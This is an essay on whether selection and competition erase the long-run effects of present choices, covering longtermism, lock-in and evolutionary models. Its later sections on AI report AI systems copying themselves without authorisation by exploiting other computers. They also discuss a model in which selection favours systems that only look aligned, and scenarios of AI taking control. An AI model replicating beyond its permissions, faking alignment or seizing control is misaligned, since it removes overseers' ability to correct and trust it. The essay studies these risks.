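# How far present choices can shape the far future if competition decides who prevails

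## What the question is and what would count as a lasting effect

Philosophers, economists and evolutionary theorists disagree about whether anything people choose today can shape the far future, meaning the centuries, and perhaps millions of years, that follow the next hundred years. Part of the disagreement is about competition. Organisms, firms and states compete for limited resources, and some survive longer, copy themselves faster or gain resources faster than their rivals. Selection is the process by which these more successful types become a larger share of the total. If selection continues for long enough, it may determine who lives in the far future and what they are like, and the result may be the same whatever anyone does now.

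The strongest version of the claim is that whatever competes best will prevail once selection has finished. What competes best depends on physical limits and on technology that somebody would have discovered eventually. A law, a war or a charitable foundation can therefore change when the winners arrive, but not who they are. The claim assumes that selection operates, favours the same traits from every starting point, and continues until it has finished, and any of these assumptions could be false. It does not assume that selection is quick or that the winners are admirable.

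### A jar of yeast

A sourdough starter shows the mechanics. A baker keeps flour, water and wild yeast in a jar, and every day she throws most of the mixture away and feeds the rest. Suppose the jar holds two strains, and between feedings the slow strain doubles while the quick strain triples. Fitness is the rate at which a type multiplies or gains resources, compared with its rivals, so the quick strain is one and a half times as fit as the slow one. Heredity is the degree to which descendants or successors keep the traits of those they come from. In the jar, daughter cells grow at the same rate as their mothers. Without heredity, the quick strain would lose its growth advantage by the next feeding.

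The ratio of quick cells to slow cells now grows by half every day:

ratio after t days = starting ratio × 1.5^t

If the quick strain starts at 1% of the yeast, it passes one half on the twelfth day and 99% on the twenty-third. If the baker starts it at 10% instead, it passes 99% on the seventeenth, about six days sooner. In general, multiplying the starting ratio of quick to slow yeast by k brings every later milestone forward by ln k / ln 1.5 days but doesn't change the outcome, which illustrates the strong claim. An end state is a composition of the population, or a repeating cycle, that selection leads to and that the population returns to after small disturbances. A jar with only the quick strain is an end state. If the baker added a spoonful of slow yeast from a neighbour's jar, the slow yeast would dwindle away again.

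The claim fails if the example is changed slightly, so that the jar holds two equally fast-growing strains and each releases a substance that slows the other. The more common strain then always grows faster. The jar now has two end states, one for each strain, and the starting mixture determines which one it reaches. The basin of an end state is the set of starting points from which selection leads to it. Here, any mixture with more than half of one strain is in that strain's basin.

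The shares of types can also change by chance rather than through differences in fitness. This is called drift. The baker keeps millions of cells each day, so chance barely affects a strain with a sizeable share, but a strain of three cells may be thrown out however fast it grows. Only drift changes the share of a neutral trait, which is one that makes no difference to fitness, such as a faint tint in the cells.

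The effect of the starting mix also fades only if the baker keeps feeding the starter. Suppose she dries it for storage after twelve days. The quick strain then makes up about 57% of the yeast if it began at 1%, and about 94% if it began at 10%. Another eleven days of feeding would have nearly erased that difference, but drying preserves it for as long as the flakes last.

### Where the question comes from

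Predicting how civilisations might colonise space is difficult because nobody knows what the colonists will want. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that if nothing travels faster than light, a selection effect may eventually determine how settlers at the frontier behave, so forecasters can reason from which behaviours spread. Hanson (2008) later argued that which "personalities" prevail among humanity's descendants, meaning their strategies, goals and habits, depends on how strongly those descendants coordinate during a crucial era. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004, 2014) considered where unguided competition might lead, including to minds with no conscious experience.

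People who want to change the far future also have rivals, as Hanson pointed out in *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*. Billions of years of competition have selected organisms, and more recently cultures, for their ability to make later ones resemble them. Most alliances lose such contests, and Hanson thought that a person who wants influence might do better to join a strong one than to stand apart. He also reported evidence that competition has not yet made competitors good at saving, even if it has long selected for control of the future. Financial returns have long stayed well above growth rates, so a patient alliance could buy future influence cheaply, but few seem to do so.

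The question has a second source in moral philosophy. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) defends the view that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today. This view requires some actions to have lasting effects. The natural doubt is that effects wash out, meaning that they fade until the future is as it would have been without the action. Greaves and MacAskill's washing-out hypothesis states this doubt in terms of expected value. It says that the expected difference in value between options shrinks so fast over time that near-term effects usually matter most. They take the doubt seriously only when it concerns what one can expect beforehand. They think it is plainly false about what actually happens, since even small acts keep changing events indefinitely, including who meets whom and who is born.

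Riley Harris, in a summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *The Scope of Longtermism*, distinguishes two worries. Effects may not persist, or they may persist but be impossible to predict. Thorstad uses the phrase "washing out" only for the second. The argument from selection belongs with the first. Most sceptics think the far future is too complicated to forecast, but someone who accepts the argument from selection thinks we can forecast it rather well and that nothing anyone does today makes a difference to the forecast.

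### Unwanted is not the same as inevitable

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the governance researcher Guive Assadi coined the term "evolutionary future" for one in which rivalry among actors pushes the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". There must be a large and persistent difference between that world and the one the dominant actors would have brought about if they had been able to steer before the competition began. The definition does not depend on whether the outcome is good, so an evolutionary future might turn out rather well.

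Three similar cases fall outside the term. When powerful actors bargain to a compromise that fully satisfies none of them, Assadi counts the result as chosen, provided it lies within the range of deals they would have accepted. Competition set up on purpose does not count either, since a society may well want its businesses to compete for customers and its politicians for votes. Assadi also excludes extinction through failed cooperation, such as a nuclear war between states that could not agree to disarm, and reserves the term for competition that continues among survivors.

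Assadi describes two ways an evolutionary future could come about. In the first, competition settles into a stable equilibrium. This is more likely if technology one day stops changing, because the same practices would then stay advantageous indefinitely. In the second, competition changes what the competitors want. This is one form of value drift, which is any change in what agents or their successors care about, whether or not selection causes it. The second is harder to correct, because a society that brings competition under control after ten thousand years will choose its future using the preferences that competition has left it with.

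None of this makes an evolutionary future inevitable, because Assadi's definition depends on whether anyone wanted the outcome, while the strong claim is about whether anyone could have changed it. In the jar with two mutually hostile strains, the one that makes worse bread may win, even though the baker could have prevented this by adding a spoonful of the other on the first day. Conversely, selection might lead from every starting point to a world that most people would have been glad to choose.

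### Three tests and a definition of lock-in

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay against the washing-out objection, MacAskill proposes three tests for a lasting effect on the far future. First, the effect could easily have failed to occur if history had gone another way. Second, it must last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan. Third, it must predictably change how good one should expect the future to be. The first test is for path dependence, which means that a later outcome depends on which of several possible earlier events happened.

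People who hold the strong claim dispute only the first test. They can agree that the winners will last and that it matters a great deal who they are, but they deny that the winners could easily have been anyone else. Historical accidents tend to fail the third test. A missed train may permanently decide which of two equally fit family lines survives, but nobody could have foreseen the direction of the effect, so it gives no one a reason to expect a better or a worse future.

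MacAskill thinks events that pass all three are fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now alive. In the Forethought essay, he expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible futures differ in worth, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity. He offers the figure as his own view and does not derive it. The strong claim, by contrast, implies almost no fall, extinction aside, because there was never much variance to remove.

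A closely related idea is lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of the world as locking in at a given time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and a much smaller set of possibilities has a non-trivial probability afterwards. Values lock in globally when all powerful actors come to hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

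The definition is clumsy, but the Forethought essay explains why simpler ones do not work. Defining lock-in as a state that nobody can leave would exclude a ruler who could change course at any time but never wants to. Defining it as a state that persists would exclude a society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and slump. It would also exclude a moment that decides some later result while everything in between keeps changing. This last case includes the hostile strains in the jar, whose outcome locks in when one strain passes one half, while the jar still looks like an even mixture. MacAskill concedes that no sharp line separates lock-in from ordinary path dependence, since "notable" uncertainty has no exact threshold.

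### How much of the result belongs to the choice

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give the first two tests a numerical form. Take a feature of the world that contributes a total value V over a duration T, given that some event happens. Let ΔV and ΔT be the changes that the event makes to each, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then:

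- significance = ΔV / ΔT
- persistence = T
- contingency = ΔT / T

Multiplied together, these give the change in value:

ΔV = significance × persistence × contingency

In their example, a feature is worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive periods. It would have been present in the second and third periods anyway, so the event adds only the first and fourth. Persistence is 4, contingency is one half, and significance is 4.5, the average of 1 and 8. The product is 9, the same as the sum of 1 and 8.

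The framework becomes more useful when persistence is very long. Suppose a group founds a way of life that will persist for a million years, but others would have founded the same thing a century later. Its contingency is 100 divided by 1,000,000, or one in ten thousand, so the founders can take credit for a hundred years of whatever the way of life is worth. Anyone looking back would be tempted to credit them with the full million years, mistaking persistence for contingency. Competition makes this mistake easy, because a practice that competition favours will last, and somebody else would probably have come up with it anyway for the same reason.

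The basic formula suits events that make something last longer. If an event changes how much of the world a group controls but not how long the group lasts, ΔT is zero and significance is undefined. MacAskill and colleagues sketch an alternative that avoids this problem by defining significance as V / T and contingency as ΔV / V. If an event raises a group's total contribution from 30 to 60 over the same period, half of the result is contingent on the event. Under uncertainty, both versions use the expected values of V and T. Multiplying the separate averages of the three factors usually gives the wrong answer.

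Another common error is to take a delay for a change of outcome. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, so that the value of the whole future is the area underneath. An "advancement" slides the curve earlier by a short time δt. If humanity ends at a date that its own progress does not affect, such as the death of the sun, the gain is approximately

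(v_τ − v_0) × δt

where v_0 is the value per year now and v_τ the value per year at the end. The length of the future does not appear. Bringing all progress forward by ten years, in a world that will climb from 1 unit a year to 10, adds about 90 units whether humanity lasts a million years or a billion. A permanent improvement of one unit a year adds a million units in the first case and a billion in the second. If progress itself brings on the end, through some dangerous invention for example, Ord's simplest model makes an advancement a loss, because everything including the end arrives sooner.

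Ord warns that many apparent transformations of history may be advancements, meaning that they only brought forward something that was going to happen anyway. Farming looks like such a case because it began independently in at least five parts of the world. The phonetic alphabet is a less clear case because it appeared only once. But a change of date can still matter, as in the dried starter example. If the competition will end at a fixed time, whoever leads then may keep the lead, and a delay of a few years can change who that is.

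For questions about who prevails, pass-through is a more direct measure. It is the change in a type's expected long-run share for each percentage point of change in its share today. In the first jar, raising the quick strain from 1% to 10% has a pass-through of zero, because the strain takes over either way. For two strains that differ only in a neutral trait, pass-through is one. Drift will eventually eliminate one of them, but a strain with 30% of the yeast today has a 30% chance of surviving, so each extra point today adds one point to its expected long-run share. For the hostile strains, moving one from 45% to 55% raises its long-run share from 0% to 100%, a pass-through of ten, while moving it from 20% to 30% leaves its long-run share at 0%.

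In these terms, the strong claim is that pass-through is zero almost everywhere. Even in the first jar, the step from no quick yeast to some is an exception. That step decides the whole outcome if no quick yeast would otherwise have got in, but it changes only when the outcome arrives if some would have blown in through the window by the end of the month.

### What it is that lasts

A pass-through figure means little unless we know what it is a share of. An individual or a regime can last, as a dynasty does. A group can keep its share of land, money or other resources while its governments change. A set of values can outlive everyone who first held it. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States may turn out to have made their values last for a very long time, since their constitution has preserved liberal values, in a modified but recognisable form, for more than two centuries. A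 kind of agent, such as a species or a type of artificial mind, can also last, whatever its members want.

Selection may affect these differently. A firm can keep its market share for a century and end up with no purpose its founder would recognise. Competition might also drive every surviving group to the same methods without changing their values, if values had no effect on competitive success. Pass-through would then be zero for methods and might be close to one for values, and an observer who looked only at the methods would wrongly conclude that nothing from the starting point had survived.

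The Forethought essay treats the persistence of values, including values that specify how they should be revised, as much more important than the persistence of any person or regime. That seems right for judging how good the future will be, though the kind of agent also matters if some kinds cannot feel anything.

### Extinction as the exception

People who think the effects of all other present choices eventually fade usually make an exception for extinction. Greaves and MacAskill explain this exception using "persistent states", conditions that, once the world enters them, are expected to last an extremely long time. The non-existence of humanity is one, because the human species will almost certainly not evolve twice. The existence of humanity is another, because it could survive for so long. People can change the odds between these two states, which differ in value, and the effect doesn't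 fade because both states persist. On the smallest of their estimates, 10^14 future lives, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives. Together with the strong claim about selection, this suggests a simple policy of preventing extinction and leaving the rest to competition.

MacAskill has since complicated the first half of that policy. He writes in the Forethought essay that if humans die out but most other mammals survive, another species will more likely than not develop intelligence and technology in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none does, he puts the chance that alien civilisations will eventually settle this part of the cosmos at around 50%. If both chances are 50%, the region has only a 25% chance of staying empty. Someone who expects the replacements to be as good as humanity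 should then value preventing extinction at about a quarter of the usual figure, which fits the 75% reduction MacAskill mentions as an example.

The probabilities are guesses. The first depends on how readily evolution produces a technological species, and Earth is our only example. But any substantial chance of replacement is enough to support his main point that preventing extinction partly determines whether anyone occupies our part of the universe and partly who does.

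That makes the simple policy hard to defend consistently. If selection leads every technological lineage to the same end state, then the descendants of raccoons or aliens would end up much as humanity's would. Extinction would then matter only because no other lineage might take humanity's place, or because one might take a long time to do so. If different lineages end up in different places, it matters who prevails, and extinction is not obviously the only present-day event that can decide that.

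MacAskill makes a similar argument about artificial intelligence. An AI that took control from humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. Anyone who thinks this would be worse for the long run is therefore comparing two futures that both contain a civilisation, and has already accepted that an event this century could make a lasting difference to the quality of what follows. According to the Forethought essay, there is no strong reason to allow that comparison but rule out one between American and Chinese hegemony. One objection is that futures under human direction resemble each other far more than they resemble any future under AI. MacAskill answers that human-directed futures which are equally easy to imagine today probably differ enormously in value. He may be right, but competition could still prevent most of those futures.

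## Checking whether selection will operate

Before asking what selection will produce, one has to check that it acts on the trait in question. It did in the sourdough jar because the two strains differed, they bred true, and one grew faster. Most competitors meet these conditions less well. Firms merge, children leave the faith they grew up in, and a state may flourish for reasons unrelated to its constitution.

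In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out conditions for selection, which Boudry (2025) lists in *The Selfish Machine* as variation in a trait, heritability of that trait, and differences in survival and reproduction that depend on it. The list does not mention genes, so it can apply to firms, customs or software, and the competitors need not know that they are competing. But each condition can fail separately. Variation is missing if every state fields the same kind of army, and heritability is missing if each new manager throws out a firm's old methods.

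### How much selection changes in one generation

Lewontin's conditions only tell us whether selection can occur. The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, gives the direction and size of the change from one generation to the next:

w̄ × Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w × d)

Here z is the amount of the trait an individual has. For a trait that is either present or absent, z is 1 or 0, its average z̄ is the share of carriers, and Δz̄ is the change in that share. An individual's fitness w is the number of successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive when carriers leave more successors on average than non-carriers. The last term covers heredity. For each parent, d is the average trait of its successors minus its own, and E averages w × d over all parents, so copying errors count for more in parents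 with more successors.

Suppose 20% of a population carries a trait, and carriers leave 1.1 successors each while everyone else leaves 1.0. Average fitness is then 1.02. The covariance between fitness and carrying the trait is 0.2 × 1.1 − 0.2 × 1.02, or 0.016. Dividing by 1.02 gives about 0.016, so if successors always resemble their parents, the trait's share rises from 20% to about 21.6%.

If 10% of the carriers' offspring lose the trait, d is −0.1 for carriers and the heredity term is 0.2 × 1.1 × −0.1, or −0.022, which lowers the trait's share by about 2.2 points. The share falls to about 19.4%, even though carriers still have more offspring than everyone else. It keeps falling because each carrier leaves only 0.99 carriers. If 5% lose the trait, each carrier leaves 1.045, and the trait spreads until it reaches 45%, where losses from copying cancel gains from selection. So a trait that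 selection favours can still disappear, or settle permanently at less than half the population.

The covariance also shows only an association, which may not be causal. In a small population, carriers of the trait may have done well by chance, which is called drift. Or the trait may accompany something else that causes their success. If companies with blue logos grow quickly because several of them happen to sell oil, blue logos will spread for a while, but there is no reason to expect them to keep spreading once the oil price falls.

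### Selection in a rich world

In a 2009 essay, Robin Hanson called the present a "dream time". Our distant ancestors lived in fragmented, slow-growing societies with incomes near subsistence, and Hanson expects our distant descendants to do the same. People in such conditions have to behave more or less adaptively, in ways that help them survive and leave descendants. But today's rich have a large buffer of wealth against their mistakes. *Dreamtime Drift*, Hanson's look back fifteen years later, reprints his claim that they "can live happily and long even while acting on crazy beliefs".

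Wealth shrinks the covariance term in the Price equation. For example, a false belief about medicine that might once have killed a family's children now costs the family some money. But selection has not stopped. People in richer nations have fewer children, while a few groups that go against the trend, such as the Hutterites, a communal Christian sect, grow much faster. Whether such a group takes over depends on heredity as well as birth rates. If it has three times as many children per head as its neighbours and attracts no converts, its share of the population grows only while more than a third of its children stay in the group.

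Hanson later thought the original essay had stopped too soon. It described the recent fall in cultural variety and selection pressure, but not the faster change within cultures or how hard and painful it might be to raise selection pressure again. These points bear on Lewontin's other two conditions, because a more uniform world culture offers less variation and a culture that remakes itself every generation has poor heredity. Selection on customs and institutions may therefore be weak today for three reasons, and a return of poverty would remove only one of them.

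Assadi also accepts that choice and imitation shape much of modern life more than competition does. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thinks makes them somewhat less competitive. But Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may not last.

One possibility is that economic growth will end. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop rising, and population growth could then push it back down to subsistence. People would have little left to spend on anything but survival. The weak point is the assumption that population will grow, since birth rates in rich countries give little sign of it. Hanson's example of the Hutterites suggests that it still could. If even a few fast-growing groups keep most of their children as members, they will in time make up most of the population and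 raise the average birth rate.

The other reason is that technology may slow down. At present it changes so quickly that a practice suited to one level of technology has no time to spread before the next level arrives. Similarly, if the baker switched the flour in the jar every ten days, and each switch reversed which strain grew faster, the quick strain would climb from 1% to about 37% and then fall back to 1%. If she stopped switching, one strain would take over. This argument covers only practices whose advantage depends on current technology, because traits that help at every level, such as a readiness to copy successful rivals, are selected for even when technology changes quickly.

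### The price of keeping one's values

Selection on values might also continue among agents that are rich and far-sighted. The hopeful view is that such agents could keep their values from affecting how they compete. They would see that acting on their values now would reduce their influence later, so they would behave as the most competitive agent would until it was safe to use their gains for what they care about. Values would then make no difference to fitness, and the covariance between values and fitness would be zero.

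This plan works only if an agent can make sure, without giving up much, that its future self and its successors will still care about the same things. It may have to give up a lot. For example, a founder who vets every new branch opens fewer branches than one who is happy to see any successor thrive. Countries that founded colonies often lost control of them, yet some of those colonies became very powerful.

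Suppose careful agents copy their values perfectly and leave an average of 1.0 successors each, while careless agents skip the checks and leave 1.1. If 5% of the careless agents' successors have different values, each careless agent leaves an average of 1.045 successors who share its values, so the careless outgrow the careful. If 10% have different values, that average drops to 0.99 and the careless fall behind. Competition would then favour an intermediate degree of care, and imperfect copying would keep producing new values for selection to act on, so competition could go on shaping values indefinitely.

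Much depends on how much effort it takes to check that a successor shares its predecessor's values. For artificial minds, it could take very little. Assadi points out that advanced AI systems might use digital error correction to preserve complicated values, need not age or die, and could perhaps be reset to an earlier state if their goals changed. But copying a file exactly is easier than redesigning a mind and establishing that the new design has the same values as the old one. The argument that competition over values will never end is therefore weaker once agents stop inventing new kinds of successor.

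### AI systems under domestication

AI systems are the newest candidates for selection. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, made an influential early case in 2023 that they already meet Lewontin's conditions, because rival models differ, each generation builds on the last, and the successful ones survive in the market. He expected competition between companies and between armed forces to push people into handing decisions to whichever agents work best. He thought the agents that spread would tend to be deceptive, power-hungry and only weakly bound by moral rules.

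The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet the conditions for selection but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it becomes less so as intelligent agents take charge of it. Dogs vary, inherit their traits and reproduce unequally, but for thousands of years breeders have mostly favoured the friendly ones. Boudry explains that an animal is domesticated when humans control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only half domesticated, while AI systems are thoroughly so. GPT-5, for example, exists because its developers built it, not because GPT-4 outcompeted its rivals and reproduced.

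Fierce competition between breeders doesn't have to produce aggressive animals either. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash. States that want powerful weapons have no use for weapons that attack their makers. If Boudry and Friederich are right, selection operates on AI but doesn't support the strong claim, because people decide what counts as fitness and could decide differently.

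Heylighen (2026) takes a similar view in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Organisms that failed to look after themselves died out, so those that remain have a drive to survive and to dominate rivals. Users, by contrast, choose AI systems for their usefulness, which Heylighen thinks, if anything, makes the systems submissive. But a trait that users reward may still be bad for them. Heylighen blames the same eagerness to please for chatbots that have encouraged users in delusions and, in some cases, suicide.

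Breeders can also fail to get what they select for. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that as AI systems grow more complex, breeders can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss a catastrophic failure that occurs very rarely. Dog breeders have the same problem, but a dog that bites after passing every test does limited damage.

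### A market that bred wrong answers

Markets can also produce traits that nobody is paying for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave populations of twenty agents arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. The agents all ran on the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market a wrong answer cost 500, while in the other errors were free but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit.

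When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt they reworded from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and did not know how the market paid, so they could not have planned what followed.

Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that charged agents for errors, and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for length, although the latter did not reward mistakes. The model calculates badly unless it writes out its working, and agents whose prompts encouraged this went bankrupt. An agent that used 309 tokens per answer, the average at the start, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth.

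The experiment also separates selection from heredity, the two halves of the Price equation. In a third set of runs with no payments, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied random others. Accuracy still rose, from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, this could be chance, or rewording may tend to make prompts more elaborate whichever ones are copied, which would be an effect of heredity and not of selection. Without this comparison, the market would have seemed to cause the whole rise to 94%. The collapse to 10% is clearer evidence of selection, since any such tendency would have raised accuracy.

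Boudry could reply that customers who want correct answers will pay for them, as they in effect did in the first market. But customers can only do this if they know which quality to pay for. Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits whose connection was already well known. Buyers of more complicated services may not discover which unpriced quality is disappearing until most of it has gone. The researchers also built variation, copying and bankruptcy into the experiment. It therefore shows that selection needs little else once these conditions are met, but not how often they are met outside the laboratory.

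### How AI systems might go feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that superintelligent AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without supervision and competed in a truly Darwinian way. They disagree about how close we are to that. Boudry argues in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that it is further off than Müller and colleagues suggest. Müller and colleagues reply that AI systems have already replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and have made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

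Self-copying supplies heredity, which is only one of Lewontin's conditions for selection. The copies must also differ in ways that make some better than others at spreading or avoiding deletion. Müller and colleagues describe the existing cases as an opportunity for evolution, not as products of it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to test for all these conditions. Their proposed "evolvability risk assessment" would examine the system of agents around a model as well as the model's abilities, and establish when a deployment can evolve enough to need special controls.

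### AI systems that depend on people

A third possibility, between domestication and the wild, is that AI systems compete for themselves but still need human help. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler supposed that machines would treat people kindly for this reason. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) examines Butler's idea with a mathematical model.

The model describes lineages of AI instances, where each instance is a fixed amount of computing power. Members of a lineage share their software and infrastructure, and they inherit a probability f of behaving in an "aligned" way. An aligned instance uses a fraction c of its resources for a service to humans, while a self-directed one uses all of its resources to replicate. Each cycle of training and deployment has a probability p of a shock, such as an infrastructure failure, that hits every instance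 at once. Afterwards, humans restore aligned instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s, where s is at least one half. The lineage may also have some capacity to restore itself, h_A, which can be compared with the human capacity, h_H.

Alignment thus costs something in normal times and pays off after a shock, much like insurance. Because growth multiplies from one cycle to the next, a single near-total loss can undo a long run of good ones. Selection therefore favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth, even if another has more offspring on average. If humans offer restoration but no other reward, and s is above one half, the favoured value of f is

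f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

or 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second subtracts for help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake, and the third for the lineage's ability to help itself.

If there is a 2% chance of a shock and the service uses 10% of resources, selection favours alignment in 20% of instances when human judgement is perfect and the lineage cannot repair itself. The figure falls to about 15% if humans judge correctly 95% of the time, and to zero if they do so about 85% of the time. Even with perfect judgement, alignment disappears once the lineage's own capacity for repair is about a fifth of humans' capacity. Butler was therefore only partly right, because dependence favours kindness only if people direct their help to kind lineages. A benefit to humanity in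 general helps every lineage equally, including those that contributed nothing.

Lo and Zhao find several ways for this arrangement to break down:

- A lineage may invest in repairing itself. Once a unit of resources buys more protection that way than through service to humans, selection switches over completely and the aligned share drops to zero.
- A growing AI population may spread a fixed amount of human help too thinly. If AI can keep growing without that help, alignment eventually disappears, even though neither the technology nor human judgement has changed.
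- People may stop checking. Telling aligned systems from self-directed ones takes effort, and if everyone shares the benefits equally, those who make the effort lose out to those who don't.

The last of these is the least convincing as a forecast. In the model, people inherit vigilance, so its decline takes human generations, each spanning perhaps 25 to 120 AI cycles. Real societies can pay inspectors out of taxes, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions might change the result. But the danger of free riding doesn't depend on heredity, because companies and governments can leave costly checks to one another within a few years.

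Direct control over replication has its own difficulties. In one of the paper's examples, evaluators misjudge one instance in ten, and penalise those they judge self-directed by reducing their number of offspring. Honest service beats every alternative only when the reduction is between about 12% and 56%. A smaller penalty leaves self-direction advantageous, while a larger one favours systems that merely look aligned, because evaluators sometimes penalise honest systems by mistake but never penalise successful fakes. This is a version of the problem that Müller and colleagues see in breeding by observed behaviour.

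Alignment established through control can also fade when control ends. Suppose serving humans leaves fully aligned systems with 5% fewer successors per AI cycle, shocks are rare, and humans help all systems equally. After 50 cycles, or about one human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances will have fallen to about 8% of its starting value. If humans continue to help aligned systems more, the change is much slower. It typically took between 12 and 45 human generations in three simulated cases.

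Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of p, c or s. The insurance result also depends on the instances of a lineage choosing independently, so that some are aligned when a shock arrives. If they all made the same choice at once, mixing would lose its advantage, and selection would generally favour a lineage that always helped or one that never did. Boudry and Friederich put much of their emphasis on the organisations that decide which systems to build and release, which the model leaves out. While those organisations keep control, what they reward probably matters more than whether AI can repair itself.

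## Working out which traits selection rewards

Two grocers compete on the same street. One wants to leave her money to a cats' home, and the other wants to die owning the largest yacht in the harbour. As long as both reinvest everything they earn, neither ambition affects their shops. But if the first grocer starts closing early to feed strays, she loses trade. Selection acts on her love of cats only through its effect on her opening hours.

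An agent's ultimate values are the things it wants for their own sake, and its strategy is how it competes. Pessimists think ultimate values always affect strategy in the end, so competition will remove every value except the wish to compete. Optimists think far-sighted agents will see this coming and keep competing, whatever their ultimate values. If the optimists are right, the strong claim fails for values even if it holds for everything else.

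### Colonists who spend everything on speed

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* provides a mathematical model for the pessimists' view. Colonists send "seeds", craft that can found a colony, towards "oases" such as stars. Each colony grows for a while and then launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so whoever lands first keeps it. Hanson assumes that the colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony decides for itself, and that the expansion has lasted long enough for selection to determine how colonists at the front behave.

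Let N be the number of seeds a colony can afford to launch, and A the number that must set out for one to survive the journey. At the front, where every oasis is still empty, each colony founds on average

G = N / A

new ones. Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in a hundred survives, so that G is 10. Another lineage could launch earlier, when it can afford only 100 seeds. It founds one colony and not ten, but it gets there sooner. As long as G is above one, some lineage can give up growth for speed and take the lead. The front becomes stable only when G has fallen to one, which means that of all the seeds an oasis sends out, a single one survives on average. By then the colonists at the front are spending all their growth on speed, whatever their ancestors wanted.

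Colonists at the front will also sacrifice a great deal to make their seeds tougher. If the risk of losing a seed is the same for every light-year, a million seeds with half that risk can reach about as far as a trillion ordinary ones.

The model's predictions are less bleak for the region behind the front, where most of the colonised universe lies. It predicts that large areas of resources will go unused there, because stragglers hurry to catch up instead of staying to build anything that takes a long time. In an email a few months before the paper, Hanson (1998) agreed that mutant "squatters" might well follow the pioneers and settle what they had left, but he had not modelled them. The result therefore describes how the fastest colonists behave but leaves open who ends up with most of the territory.

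It also depends on there being many generations of colonists, since selection acts over generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists travel in short hops. If seeds can cross very long distances in one flight, few generations separate the first launch from the last landing, and competitive pressure has less time to change the colonists.

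### Minds that give up play

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes two ways competition could remove most of what people value while civilisation kept growing more complex. Both involve uploads, which are human minds copied into software. In the first, minds can be split into modules and the modules rented out. An upload that hires a module for arithmetic, then one for language, and finally one to make its personal decisions does better than an upload that handles everything itself, so uploads that keep their whole minds lose ground. The result could be a rich and highly intelligent economy in which nobody is conscious.

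In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but have no fun. Humour, love, games and art helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but the most competitive way of life in the future might be endless repetitive work.

Play might survive as a way of advertising one's qualities. A peacock's tail is a handicap that only a healthy bird can bear, and dancing or joking may have spread among humans because they display qualities that are hard to fake. Bostrom doubts that signaling will preserve these activities. Much display exists to attract mates, which uploads wouldn't need. An auditor might also inspect a mind directly, just as lenders today rely more on bank statements than on a Rolex. And some displays have no value in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for prestige by publicly destroying their own wealth.

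Bostrom doesn't predict either scenario. Minds of roughly human scope might turn out to be efficient, for example if a mathematics module works well only with the language module it developed alongside. He aims to undermine confidence that evolution will keep producing things we value because it has done so up to now.

Bostrom also distinguishes two ways to lose. Agents who keep their consciousness and hobbies, whom he calls "eudaemonic", might lose their resources to fitter rivals and die out. Or they might keep everything they have while the rivals fill the rest of the universe, so that their share shrinks towards zero. He counts the second as a disaster too, because of what the eudaemonic agents could have done with the rest of the universe.

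### Wanting descendants for their own sake

Evolution gave people a mix of habits and desires, and a direct wish for offspring is not the strongest of them. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will know, directly and abstractly, that they value having more descendants. Mixed desires can serve an animal well in the surroundings that shaped them, but an agent that knows it wants descendants can make a new plan whenever its surroundings change, so it will tend to leave more of them in a varied world.

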